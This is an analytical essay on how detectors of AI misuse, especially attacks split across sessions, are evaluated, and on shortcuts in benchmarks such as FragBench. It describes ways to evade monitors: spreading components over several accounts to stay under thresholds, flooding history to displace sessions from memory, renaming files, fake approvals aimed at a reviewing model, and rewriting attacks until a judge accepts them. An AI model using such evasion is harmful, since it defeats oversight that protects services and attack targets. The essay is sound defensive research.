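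In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a clear shortcut in the 1999 data. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many machines can pass it on. The values 126 and 253 occurred only in attack traffic, while most of the background traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could therefore identify attacks by this counter, even though it had nothing to do with hacking. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, the detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but the reasons for the detections were more plausible.

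In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that researchers should work out why a detector succeeds or fails instead of only reporting its score. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In one of their own experiments, a detector of malicious Android apps treated the web address of Google's app store as one of the best signs that an app was harmless. The harmless apps came mostly from that store and the malicious ones from elsewhere, so the detector had partly learned where each app came from.

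### Scripted attacks, unscripted users

A recent dataset still has this problem. Niloy, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs*, recorded 870 sessions of 20 minutes each on Windows computers. They study attacks on computers, not misuse of AI services. In the 70 attack sessions, two researchers played the attacker and the victim, following a fixed timetable. The attacker's remote-control program started at minute 2, the search for passwords at minute 6, the theft of files at minute 15 and the final damage at minute 18. In the 800 benign sessions, people did everyday tasks without a strict script.

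The attack sessions contain 2.2 times as many system events as the benign ones. Part of this difference is real, because malware starts programs and changes settings. But fitting a whole intrusion into 20 minutes also raises the count. An intruder who took two weeks would leave far fewer events in most 20-minute periods.

Niloy and colleagues then trained three small language models to classify blocks of seven events as normal or suspicious. Training raised accuracy from about 8% to between 90% and 97%. The researchers take this as evidence that the dataset contains a learnable signal, but warn that the models may have learned patterns in the structure of the simulation.

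Accuracy is a poor measure because 91% of the test blocks were normal. A program that labeled every block normal would have been more accurate than the weakest of the three trained models. The best model did learn something, since it caught 97% of the suspicious blocks and wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal ones. But each block came with its session's ID and its position in the session. With a fixed timetable, the position alone shows which stage of an attack to expect. If the training and test data included blocks from the same sessions, which the paper doesn't rule out, a model could also have learned which IDs belonged to attacks.

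### Detectors that never read the requests

*FragBench* is the most informative of the datasets of decomposed attacks because it describes both its attack logs and its benign logs in detail and reports results for seven detectors. The attack logs come from agents that ran real tools in a sandbox, while a language model made up the benign logs. Each detector decides whether a single tool event (a call to a tool or its result) belongs to an attack. Four of the detectors are graph neural networks, which connect related events and let each event's score depend on its neighbours. The other three are simpler classifiers.

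| Detector | Type | F1 on all 24 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | graph | 0.956 |
| GraphSAGE | graph | 0.948 |
| GIN | graph | 0.937 |
| GAT | graph | 0.936 |
| Small neural network | simple | 0.905 |
| Support vector machine | simple | 0.881 |
| Boosted trees | simple | 0.878 |

All seven start from the same 121 numbers for each event, none of which describes the wording of a request. Twenty-nine of them describe the event itself: whether it is a call or a result, whether it succeeded, where it comes in the session, how many bytes went in and out, and which of the 20 most common tools the agent used. The other 92 count and summarise the neighbouring events.

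Those 92 numbers come in four groups of 23, one for each way in which two events can be neighbours. The events can be a call and its result, follow one another in a session, belong to the same session, or mention the same file, web address or machine. Only the last of these can connect different sessions. So 98 of the 121 numbers describe an event and its own session, and at most 23 carry evidence from other sessions. (The builders also define a link between events with nearly identical inputs, which could connect sessions in the graph models.)

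### Two explanations for the scores

The builders conclude that their detectors pick up a signal spread across sessions, and that a defence has to model the connections between sessions. The graph models offer some support for this, scoring 3 to 5 points above the best simple classifier. The file names that recur across an attack's sessions are also a real trace of how the attacker combined the pieces.

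The other explanation is that the detectors learned to tell logs of real execution from invented ones. The numbers they take as input are well suited to this, because file sizes and errors in the attack logs came from running the attacks, while those in the benign logs followed the builders' instructions. The sandbox also includes tools for guessing passwords and disguising malware. If the benign projects seldom used such tools, the choice of tool would often be enough to identify an attack.

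The choice of tool isn't necessarily a shortcut, because real intruders also guess passwords. But it is evidence from a single event, so a detector that relied on it wouldn't need to connect any sessions.

The graph models' lead fits both explanations. Suppose the sizes of the invented tool results are slightly too regular. One result would reveal little, but combining the results from a whole session could support a fairly confident classification. A graph model would therefore exploit this shortcut better than a simple classifier, just as it would make better use of real links between sessions.

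Comparing the seven detectors with the single-request judge doesn't show whether they can detect attacks across sessions, because the rewriter tuned the attacks against that judge. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would train the same detector three times: first on the 29 numbers about the event, then with the 69 about its session added, and finally with the 23 about shared files and addresses added too. A large improvement at the last step would be good evidence for cross-session detection.

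The dataset's builders write that their benign data "may be statistically distinguishable from malicious on some axis we did not measure". Little of what the detectors read could come from other sessions, so differences in how the benign and malicious data were built probably explain a good part of the scores, though nobody has measured how much.

### The same campaigns in training and test

The builders split their data by "outer sample", with 70% for training and 30% for testing, so that no sample has events in both sets. The paper doesn't define the term, but the data files group tool events into sessions and sessions into chains, so a sample is probably one chain, meaning one variant of an attack or one benign project.

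This prevents the crudest kind of overlap, but it doesn't keep the training and test campaigns separate, because all 24 campaigns have results in the test data. With 100 variants of each campaign, a detector would have trained on about 70 before being tested on the other 30. Because a campaign's variants all split the attack in the same way, the agent probably calls similar tools in a similar order. A detector that memorised 24 sequences of tools could therefore score well, and the reported scores don't show how it would do on a campaign it hadn't seen.

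### Why F1 varies so much between campaigns

The best model, GCN, has an F1 of 0.814 on two campaigns but only 0.063 on Operation Dream Job, a campaign from Google's reports. The low score is mostly due to how few attack events that campaign has, so it doesn't show that the model can't detect the campaign.

For each campaign, the builders compare that campaign's attack events with all the benign events in the test data. The false alarms are therefore the same every time. With $P$ attack events and $N$ benign events,

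$$F_1 = \frac{2rP}{(1+r)P + fN},$$

where $r$ is the share of attack events that the detector flags and $f$ is the share of benign events that it flags. When $P$ is small, $fN$ dominates and F1 is low, even if the detector catches nearly every attack event.

We can check this explanation against the reported accuracies. In a tiny campaign, almost all events are benign, so accuracy is close to $1-f$, where $f$ is the false positive rate. GCN's accuracy on Operation Dream Job is 0.947, so $f$ is about 5.3%. The table assumes this rate, a recall of 95%, and 10,000 benign events.

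| Campaign | Attack events (estimated) | Caught | False alarms | F1 | Accuracy, calculated | Accuracy, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Dream Job | 19 | 18 | 530 | 0.063 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Job scheme (Anthropic's account) | 573 | 544 | 530 | 0.661 | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| Mapping a company's accounts | 1,380 | 1,311 | 530 | 0.814 | 0.947 | 0.946 |

The estimated event counts were chosen to reproduce the reported F1, so the match in that column is not evidence for them. The reported accuracies do test the estimates, and for all 24 campaigns they are within 0.004 of the calculated value. Adding up the estimates for every campaign also gives an overall F1 of 0.957, compared with the reported 0.956. One false-positive rate and roughly one recall can therefore account for nearly all the variation.

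The builders give a similar explanation, but part of it is puzzling. They attribute the shortage of attack events to Operation Dream Job having only 16 sub-requests, although no split in the dataset has more.

These F1 and accuracy figures can't show which campaigns are hard to detect. If GCN had caught half of 38 events from Operation Dream Job instead of 18 out of 19, both would have been nearly the same. Recall for each campaign would show this, but the paper doesn't report it.

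The overall F1 has the opposite problem. By the same estimate, the test data has about 1.5 attack events for every benign one, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.75. The lowest of the seven scores, 0.878, looks less impressive next to that than next to zero. (At a realistic prevalence, precision would be far lower for all seven.)

The paper reports results only for single events, which also makes the detectors look better. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 5.3% per event would mean at least one false flag in about 80% of honest projects with 30 events. The builders' method scores a whole chain of events by its most suspicious event, but the paper gives no results for chains.

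### Checks on a benchmark written by one model

In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, Gemma 4 completed both the harmful and the benign traces, which avoids *FragBench*'s problem of having different writers for the two kinds of trace. But Gemma may write differently when prompted to portray an attack, and the paper includes several checks for this.

The first is to use other models as monitors, in case Gemma is unusually good at judging text it wrote. It doesn't seem to be. When the monitor judged the overall intent of a conversation, Gemma had an AUC of 0.961, and nine other models had between 0.941 and 0.968. The lowest score came from a model with only 2 billion parameters, so the attacks must be fairly easy to spot for some reason. But if Gemma's attacks contain a giveaway, all ten models can use it. As Pramod and colleagues point out, changing the monitor can't remove effects of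 the generator, because every monitor reads the same traces.

They also had Gemma write 50 of the harmful traces again without seeing the attacker's goal. The same monitor flagged 42 of the original traces and 40 of the new ones, and its AUC over the first eight messages went from 0.885 to 0.881. These results are reassuring, but the test had little chance of finding a problem because 34 of the 40 first flags on the new traces were on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions. A monitor that judges the agent's actions would have been a better choice, since Gemma wrote the agent's messages.

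Another test masked the user's stated intent and then the agent's commentary as well. Recall rose from 70% to 72% and then to 84%, though it should have dropped if the commentary had been revealing the attacks. The rise is hard to interpret because the threshold was set on unmasked benign traces, and a trace with missing text may look suspicious for that reason alone.

Pramod and colleagues also checked whether their data reproduces effects known from earlier work. On all nine models tested both ways, monitors that read the whole conversation had an AUC 0.033 to 0.089 higher than those that read one message. But the sub-requests came from DecomposedHarm, the dataset on which earlier researchers had found the same effect, so this is only weakly independent evidence. Safety classifiers also did worse on a threat outside their categories, as expected, and monitors overreacted to text that merely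 sounded harmful. The researchers acknowledge that, despite this agreement with earlier work, their new findings still rest on synthetic data.

Finally, they repeated the test with thresholds set beforehand, using 500 random divisions of the benign traces. Gemma's score for flagging attacks inside the harm window fell by 12 points on average, while its recall hardly changed. This test checks the effect of the choice of threshold but not the effect of the generator, because Gemma wrote the benign traces in both parts of each division.

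The benchmark has not been checked with a second generator. If another model wrote traces from the same seeds and the monitors scored about the same on both versions, Gemma's habits could hardly explain the scores. This check would take little computing time, since Pramod and colleagues estimate that writing the entire benchmark took 8 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor, plus an hour or two for retries.

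### An audit for shortcuts

A builder can look for shortcuts with five tests. None is conclusive alone, because most of the outcomes have more than one explanation.

| Test | If the score is high | If the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on sizes, counts and times, without any text | There is a shortcut, or attackers really differ in these respects | Sizes and counts don't give attacks away, though the wording might |
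| Train a classifier on one request at a time | Single requests give attacks away | A stateful detector that does well must be using more than single requests |
| Test a detector on campaigns that were not in its training data | It learned something the campaigns share, which may be a shortcut | It mostly memorised particular campaigns |
| Test it on data from a different generator | It doesn't depend on the original generator | It probably does |
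| Test it on another dataset | It learned something general | It learned a shortcut, or the new attacks are unfamiliar |

*FragBench*'s seven detectors amount to a metadata-only test, and their scores are high. The next step is to find out which metadata values the detectors rely on most and whether real attackers would show the same pattern. Calls to a password-guessing tool are a fair clue, because an intruder has to look for passwords somehow. A detector that relies on the size of tool results has probably learned how the data was made, because no attacker needs results of a particular size.

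The classifier that sees one request at a time should be trained on the dataset, with each request given the label of its trace. A ready-made safety judge can't replace it, because it hasn't learned which quirks of wording belong to which class. In the simplified job scheme, fraudsters and honest applicants ask for cover letters in the same way, so a trained classifier should do no better than guessing. An AUC of 0.95 would mean that the generator had introduced differences between the two classes' requests.

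The builder should hold out whole campaigns when testing a detector. For *FragBench*, this means training on 23 campaigns, testing on the remaining one and repeating the process for all 24. Two campaigns describe the same job scheme, so they should be held out together. The builder should also hold out some benign themes, or the detector will be tested on new attacks but familiar kinds of benign work.

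The result would be less precise than one from 2,400 independent attacks, because the attacks come from at most 24 independent plans. If recall varied between campaigns with a standard deviation of 20 points, average recall would have a standard error of about 4 points. A detector could also score well by using a shortcut that all the campaigns share. In *FragBench*, for example, every attack ran in the sandbox, including those in the held-out campaigns.

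Changing how some of the data is generated directly tests whether a detector has learned how the data was made. For *FragBench*, this would mean executing some of the benign projects instead of only imagining them. If a detector flagged 5% of the imagined projects and 60% of the executed ones, it would mostly be detecting execution. If it flagged about 5% of both, that would rule out execution as the explanation for its results.

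This is also the most useful of the five tests for a monitor that is prompted rather than trained on the dataset. Holding out campaigns makes no difference to such a monitor, but a generator that makes attacks sound suspicious can still affect its results.

The best evidence from testing detectors on another dataset comes from single prompts, not histories. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor. With Llama-3.1-8B and the usual random split into training and test data, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

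A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to label the prompt. But the detector's accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both classes, so single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop.

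A new dataset brings new kinds of attack as well as new formatting, so unfamiliar attacks may also explain part of the drop. A low score on another dataset is therefore a reason to run the other tests, not proof of a shortcut. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem when datasets share a method. DecomposedHarm and the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues share their sub-requests, so good transfer between them would be little evidence against a shortcut. *FragBench* and DecompBench are a better pair because they have different goals, tools and builders.

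A low score on any of the tests is reassuring only if the classifier works. Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.500 for one monitor with its reasoning mode on and 0.967 with it off. With reasoning on, the model had used up its output limit before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest value instead. This failure is easy to detect by counting the distinct scores, which had fallen from 303 to 10.

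If the audit finds a shortcut, the builder should change the data, because training the detector to ignore the shortcut doesn't seem to work well. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their source datasets, and the best improved accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. Removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

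## Whether results on constructed attacks carry over to real ones

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the attackers in a constructed dataset. Anyone who concludes that it would catch about 80% of real attackers, with as few false alarms as in the test, relies on four premises:

- Real attacks have the features by which the detector recognised the constructed ones.
- The benign traffic in the test resembles the service's own traffic.
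- The labels mark the harm that the service wants to prevent.
- Attackers won't change what they do because of the detector.

None of these is exactly true, and how much that matters depends on the detector.

### Do real attacks have the same features?

Dataset builders have almost no complete histories of real split attacks to compare with their constructed ones, so a detector may have learned to recognise something that only constructed attackers do.

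A constructed trace only has to resemble a real one in the features that the detector uses. Isak and Dressman argue that what a user has obtained is much harder to disguise than what the user claims to want. Anyone who builds a phishing kit needs a fake login page and an email, whatever reason they give for the requests. Similarly, a detector that counts the different names on one account's résumés doesn't depend on how the fraudster words the requests.

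This defence is weaker when attackers can get a part elsewhere. A phisher who already has a login page won't ask for one, so Magnet's record of that user will have no entry for it. Also, in Isak and Dressman's test, experts both split up the attacks and wrote the list of capabilities, so the attacks probably fit the list better than attacks split by someone else would.

Even if every trace is realistic, the dataset may contain the wrong mix of attackers. Real recall is

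$$r_{\text{real}} = \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real attackers who are of kind $k$ and $r_k$ is the recall on that kind. For example, attackers who slip and send an openly harmful request are easier to catch, so a dataset with too many of them overstates recall. Nobody knows the real shares, but a builder who reports recall for each kind lets others redo the sum later.

Some kinds of attacker will be missing from the dataset. If the kinds it includes make up 70% of real attackers and the detector catches 80% of those, the detector's overall recall could be anything from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the other 30% it catches.

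### Is the benign traffic representative?

Constructed benign traffic comes from public chat logs, benchmark runs or a language model. It tends to include few honest users whose work looks suspicious, and it doesn't change with the news as real traffic does.

A company that runs an AI service can avoid this problem by running the detector on its own traffic for a week without acting on the flags. If the detector flags 0.5% of accounts, and the company is confident that attackers hold at most 0.1% of them, the false-positive rate must be between 0.4% and 0.5%. This calculation doesn't require any labels, so this premise is the easiest of the four to replace with a measurement, though only for someone who has the traffic.

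### Do the labels track harm?

Labels in a constructed dataset record what the builder intended, which may not match what the trace contains. Pramod and colleagues had their own data relabelled and found that some traces labelled as attacks contained no harmful action. If 12% of the traces labelled as attacks are like this and a detector correctly doesn't flag them, its measured recall can't exceed 88%.

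The labels on real traffic are probably worse, because they mostly come from earlier detectors. Suppose a service has 100 attackers and its old detector found 40 of them. A new detector flags 20 honest users and 60 attackers, including 30 of those 40.

| | Against the truth | Against the company's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 38% |

The 30 attackers that only the new detector found count as false alarms, so the company might reject the detector as imprecise. Lee's simulation is a more extreme example: the same detector scored far lower against a safety team's labels than against the true ones. Lee concludes that the detector was more accurate than the team's labels. But Lee chose how late and how wrong the simulated labels were, so the result shows that the effect can be large but doesn't measure its size at any real company.

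### Will attackers adapt?

This premise is the hardest to defend, because the attackers in a fixed dataset knew nothing about the detector under test. Pramod and colleagues accept that results on their benchmark probably overestimate safety, since a real adversary can always be more inventive. They say robustness to a deliberate adversary can't be inferred from good scores, and warn against treating their AUCs as evidence that a monitor is ready for real traffic.

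The red-team exercise in the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues shows what a fixed dataset can miss. The testers could see how the monitor grouped their sessions and how suspicious it rated each one, and they could start again at any time. They made more than 100,000 attacks. By changing file names and vocabulary, they could spread one attack over several groups, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups.

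Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals in 644 sessions, and the monitor caught 528 of them (82%). The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up, so the sessions weren't independent. If they had been, an attacker with five attempts would have had a 63% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation. The paper's main text gives no catch rate for attacks that testers spread across accounts, which would be the most useful number here.

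Adaptation may be a smaller problem in practice, because adapting takes attempts that leave evidence, and because the attackers in the logs that Cisco Talos recovered made little effort to hide.

The second reason is weak because Talos also said that the safeguards "did not provide much protection", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. People who get what they want by falsely claiming permission have no reason to try cleverer methods. If a new detector stopped them, some would give up, some would switch to another model, and some would learn those methods.

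A detector's design also affects how easily an attacker can evade it. Isak and Dressman found that an attacker could push the important sessions out of a rival detector's limited memory by flooding the history with duplicates. Magnet isn't vulnerable to this, because obtaining the same capability twice adds nothing to the record. But an attacker could still evade it by using several accounts. If the threshold is four out of eight components, the attacker could collect three components on each of two accounts and two on a third, and no account would reach the threshold.

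A dataset of saved red-team sessions is useful only for a while. It is a good check that a revised detector still catches old attacks, but the recorded attackers were adapting to the previous version, so it doesn't test the revised detector against attackers who adapt to it.

### Constructed and observed habits

The table compares typical constructed attacks with the attackers described in company reports and recovered logs. The last column shows whether the constructed version makes detection easier or harder.

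| | Constructed attacks | Observed attackers | Effect of the constructed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts | mostly removed | common, often followed by more persuasion | harder |
| Routine debugging | little | a large part of some logs | probably easier |
| Disguise | in some datasets, rewritten until a judge accepts it | plain claims of ownership or permission | harder for some detectors, unknown for others |
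| Timing | random order | bursts in at least one campaign, several weeks of activity in others | harder than for bursts, unknown overall |
| Text saved between sessions | usually only what the next part needs | standing instructions, target lists | harder, if the service can read the saved text |
| Accounts | one stable account, or a new one for each part | pools of accounts, stolen keys | easier with one account, harder with a new one each time |
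| Other models | every part goes to one service | some attackers switch after a refusal | easier |

Refused attempts give a detector more evidence, while routine debugging can bury it.

The effect of disguise is harder to judge. Real attackers who simply claim to have permission leave the risky request visible, so a detector that ignores such claims should catch them more easily than it catches carefully reworded attacks. But the models in the Talos logs often accepted such claims, and a detector based on a similar model could make the same mistake.

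These differences can make a detector's test results either too pessimistic or too optimistic. A stateless detector would probably do better against the attackers in these logs than on a dataset like the hardened version of *FragBench*. A stateful detector tested only on attackers with one stable account would probably do worse against them than it did in testing. But the attackers in these logs were caught or left their logs exposed, and more careful attackers may be closer to the constructed ones.

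### The case for constructed data

Constructed data can include attacks that nobody has carried out yet. For the most serious harms, such as biological weapons, a company would want to test its detector before the first real case, when there is no observed data to test it on.

Constructed data also solves the problem that malicious requests are rare, because a builder can make 1,000 of them instead of searching for real ones. Lee calculates that if one request in 10,000 is malicious, a company has to search ten million requests to collect 1,000 malicious ones. It would then have to recognise them, which is the task it wanted to test the detector on.

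The builder also knows which traces were meant as attacks. *FragBench* and similar datasets use language models to write whole logs, which can contradict themselves. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting employees who steal from or sabotage their employers, avoids this by using a conventional simulation to generate the events, logs and labels. Language models write only the prose, such as the text of emails. A builder could do the same for the job-application scheme. The simulation would have a contractor ask for a cover letter on Monday from one account and for interview answers three weeks later from another, and a model would supply only the wording. This would keep the labels and logs consistent, though it wouldn't make the simulated contractor behave like a real one.

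Researchers can rerun a constructed test with one thing changed, such as the number of accounts, and attribute any difference in the score to that change. They can't do this with past real traffic, because they can't change how many accounts the attackers used. Pramod and colleagues also plan to publish every suspicion score from their monitors, so that others can try different thresholds without running the models again.

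Finally, researchers can share constructed data without exposing anyone's conversations, so outsiders can check results and find mistakes in the labels.

### The case for observed data

The main advantage of observed data is that it can reveal tactics that researchers hadn't thought of. A builder who has never heard of a fraudster saving a claim of permission in a model's memory won't include that tactic in a dataset. Real traffic also has the right mix of honest work, and attackers' histories contain the failures and irrelevant requests that builders tend to leave out.

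The worst defect of data on real misuse is that it omits the misuse nobody detected, which is what a better detector should find. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't fix this.

Observed data also goes out of date as models improve, safeguards change, and attackers respond to both. Lee cites a campaign in which the Chinese company MiniMax sought to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models and switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A log from 2025 may be a poor guide to what attackers do with the models of late 2026.

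Outsiders rarely get data on confirmed attacks. Lee gives three reasons why companies don't publish it, apart from users' privacy. Publishing would reveal how much misuse got through, could create legal trouble, and would show attackers which behaviour the detectors look for. These reasons will probably still hold in a few years, so researchers shouldn't plan on a large public release.

A few sources of observed data don't depend on a company's detector:

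- Recovered logs, such as those Talos collected, include people whom no company had noticed.
- Some cases become known because of the harm itself. The 2025 benchmark paper by Brown and colleagues describes a man who used ChatGPT before exploding a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His reported questions included one about whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Investigations like this can uncover a history that no detector flagged, but only after an attack, and there are very few of them.
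- A honeypot is a system that researchers leave exposed so that they can record who breaks in. Lee cites honeypots run by the security company Pillar Security, which recorded about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days, or roughly 39,000 in total. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a system, so every session is unauthorised. But many intruders want free access to a model or want to resell it, and the requests that follow may be harmless.

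### One detector on both kinds of traffic

The most direct way to test whether results carry over is to run the same detector on constructed and real traffic and compare the scores. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison for split attacks. The closest comparison involves a classifier built to detect individual conversations about developing nuclear weapons.

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear conversations, as Axios reported in August 2025 in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*. The NNSA tested Claude models for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated both concerning and benign test prompts, more than 300 in total according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect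 concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labeled these prompts correctly.

The classifier judged 96.2% of the constructed prompts correctly and detected 94.8% of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms, which Anthropic took to suggest that it wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The published figures don't support such a strong conclusion. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. These errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. Zero false alarms in 80 benign prompts is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

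Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it did raise false alarms. News from the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as discussions of current events. This is limited evidence that reviewing conversations together can clear honest users as well as catch attackers.

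Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but doesn't say how many conversations it read, how many it flagged or what share of the flags were correct. The only successful detection Anthropic describes is of its own staff, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts. The false-positive rate of zero didn't carry over, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the detection rate of 94.8% did. Results on split attacks would probably carry over less well, because the requests in those attacks are meant to look ordinary.

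Researchers in other areas of security have run related tests, training detectors on synthetic data and trying them on real data. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025) covers three families of malicious phone apps. Detectors trained on real samples of one family, Airpush, were about 98% accurate. Across the study, detectors trained only on synthetic samples did much worse on real malware, and adding synthetic samples to the real ones slightly lowered performance.

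*Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) is more encouraging. Its researchers had language models generate records of wireless network traffic, including attacks that flood a network or impersonate a device. They trained detectors on these records, tested them on an existing dataset, AWID3, and concluded that the synthetic traffic closely matched AWID3's. But AWID3 records attacks that other researchers staged in a laboratory, so the result isn't evidence about criminals' attacks. Flooding is also much easier to imitate than a month of somebody's requests, because its main feature is volume.

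Neither study shows whether results on a constructed test dataset carry over to real attacks. Synthetic attacks can be too narrow to train a good detector and still rank existing detectors in the right order. To find out, a researcher would have to score several detectors on both constructed and real attacks and compare the rankings. If the order stayed the same, the constructed data would be useful for choosing between detectors even if every score was lower on real traffic.

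### Planting labelled attackers in live traffic

A company can combine constructed attacks with real traffic by having a red team (people it pays to act as attackers) use ordinary accounts on the live service. The company records which accounts these are but keeps that information from the detector and the people who review its flags. Something close to this happened by accident with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, when staff triggered it without knowing it was running. They weren't trying to split up or hide their requests, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of their prompts the classifier caught.

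To test split attacks properly, the red team would need accounts with some history, several weeks to run the attacks, and goals whose results are safe to produce. Suppose it runs 100 campaigns and the detector catches 30. Suppose also that reviewers confirm 12 real attackers among the other flags from the same period. If real attackers were as easy to catch as planted ones, there would be about $12/0.30 = 40$ of them, and the detector would have missed 28. Software engineers use the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

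With only 100 planted campaigns, recall could plausibly be between 21% and 39%, which would put the number of real attackers between about 31 and 57. The bigger uncertainty is whether the planted attackers resemble real ones. If real attackers were half as likely to be caught as planted ones, there would be 80 of them. Planting therefore deals with the benign traffic and the labels, but it doesn't show whether the attacks are realistic.

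### Running outsiders' detectors on private logs

A company could also run a detector written by outsiders on its own logs and return only totals, so that no conversation leaves its systems. Anthropic's work with the NNSA partly followed this arrangement. The agency supplied expert knowledge, and Anthropic built and ran the classifier. The NNSA needed to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the agency checked the classifier's verdicts only on synthetic prompts.

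To make the totals trustworthy, the outsiders could fix the threshold and the list of numbers to report before the company runs anything. Reviewers with permission to read the conversations could then check a random sample of the flags, which would give good estimates of the false-positive rate and precision, but not of recall. Attackers are so rare among the unflagged accounts that a random sample of those accounts would probably contain none. Planted accounts do provide an estimate of recall, so a company would do best to combine the two designs.

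### Rebuilding attacks from recovered logs

*FragBench* starts from published reports, which describe an attacker's goals and methods but rarely the requests. A dataset builder with access to recovered logs could start from the requests, keep their order, timing and failures, replace the names and addresses, and insert the edited requests into a stream of benign traffic.

This would preserve the habits that constructed attacks lack, but a log from one computer may not include the attacker's other machines and accounts, and it may contain data stolen from victims. The correct label can also be unclear, as with the security tester whose 64 sessions didn't show whether the work was legitimate.

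The builder also has to keep the original replies. If a newer model answers the requests, it may refuse one the old model fulfilled, and the attacker's next message would no longer make sense. A rebuilt trace is therefore better for testing detectors than for testing whether a current model would help. With only a few logs available, their best use may be to check which constructed traces look most like them.

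### Who gets to use the data

The builders have made different decisions about access:

| Dataset | Open to everyone | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| BSD | the paper's description of the method | the questions |
| *FragBench* | attacks from before the rewriting, benign logs, code | rewritten attacks, sensitive prompts |
| Pramod and colleagues' benchmark | planned release of all traces, labels and scores | nothing announced |
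| Lee's simulated sessions | the dataset | nothing announced |

Brown and colleagues restrict access to BSD because its questions concern dangerous biology and hacking, and because they selected questions that weak models can't answer. They still describe their attacks in detail, arguing that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk. Pramod and colleagues expect little harm from a full release because the goals in their dataset come from datasets that are already public, no tools ran, and the traces are no more detailed than the goals. Both decisions seem reasonable given what each dataset contains.

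*FragBench* is a harder case, because anyone can download the rewriting program and the attacks it starts from. The builders withhold the prompts that got Claude to do the rewriting without refusing, but someone who wrote their own prompts, or used a model that refuses less, could probably produce a similar set. The restriction adds less work for an attacker than it might seem, though it keeps the finished attacks from circulating freely.

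Restrictions also affect how far outsiders can trust a score. Fewer people can check a restricted dataset for wrong answer keys or shortcuts, and researchers without access have to use a different version, as with *FragBench*'s two tiers. But developers can tune a detector to a public dataset until its score means little, and attackers can practice against published detectors. A builder could publish the program and a sample of traces for inspection, keep a second set of goals private, and score other people's detectors on it. The private set would need new goals from time to time, since each reported score gives developers some information about its contents.
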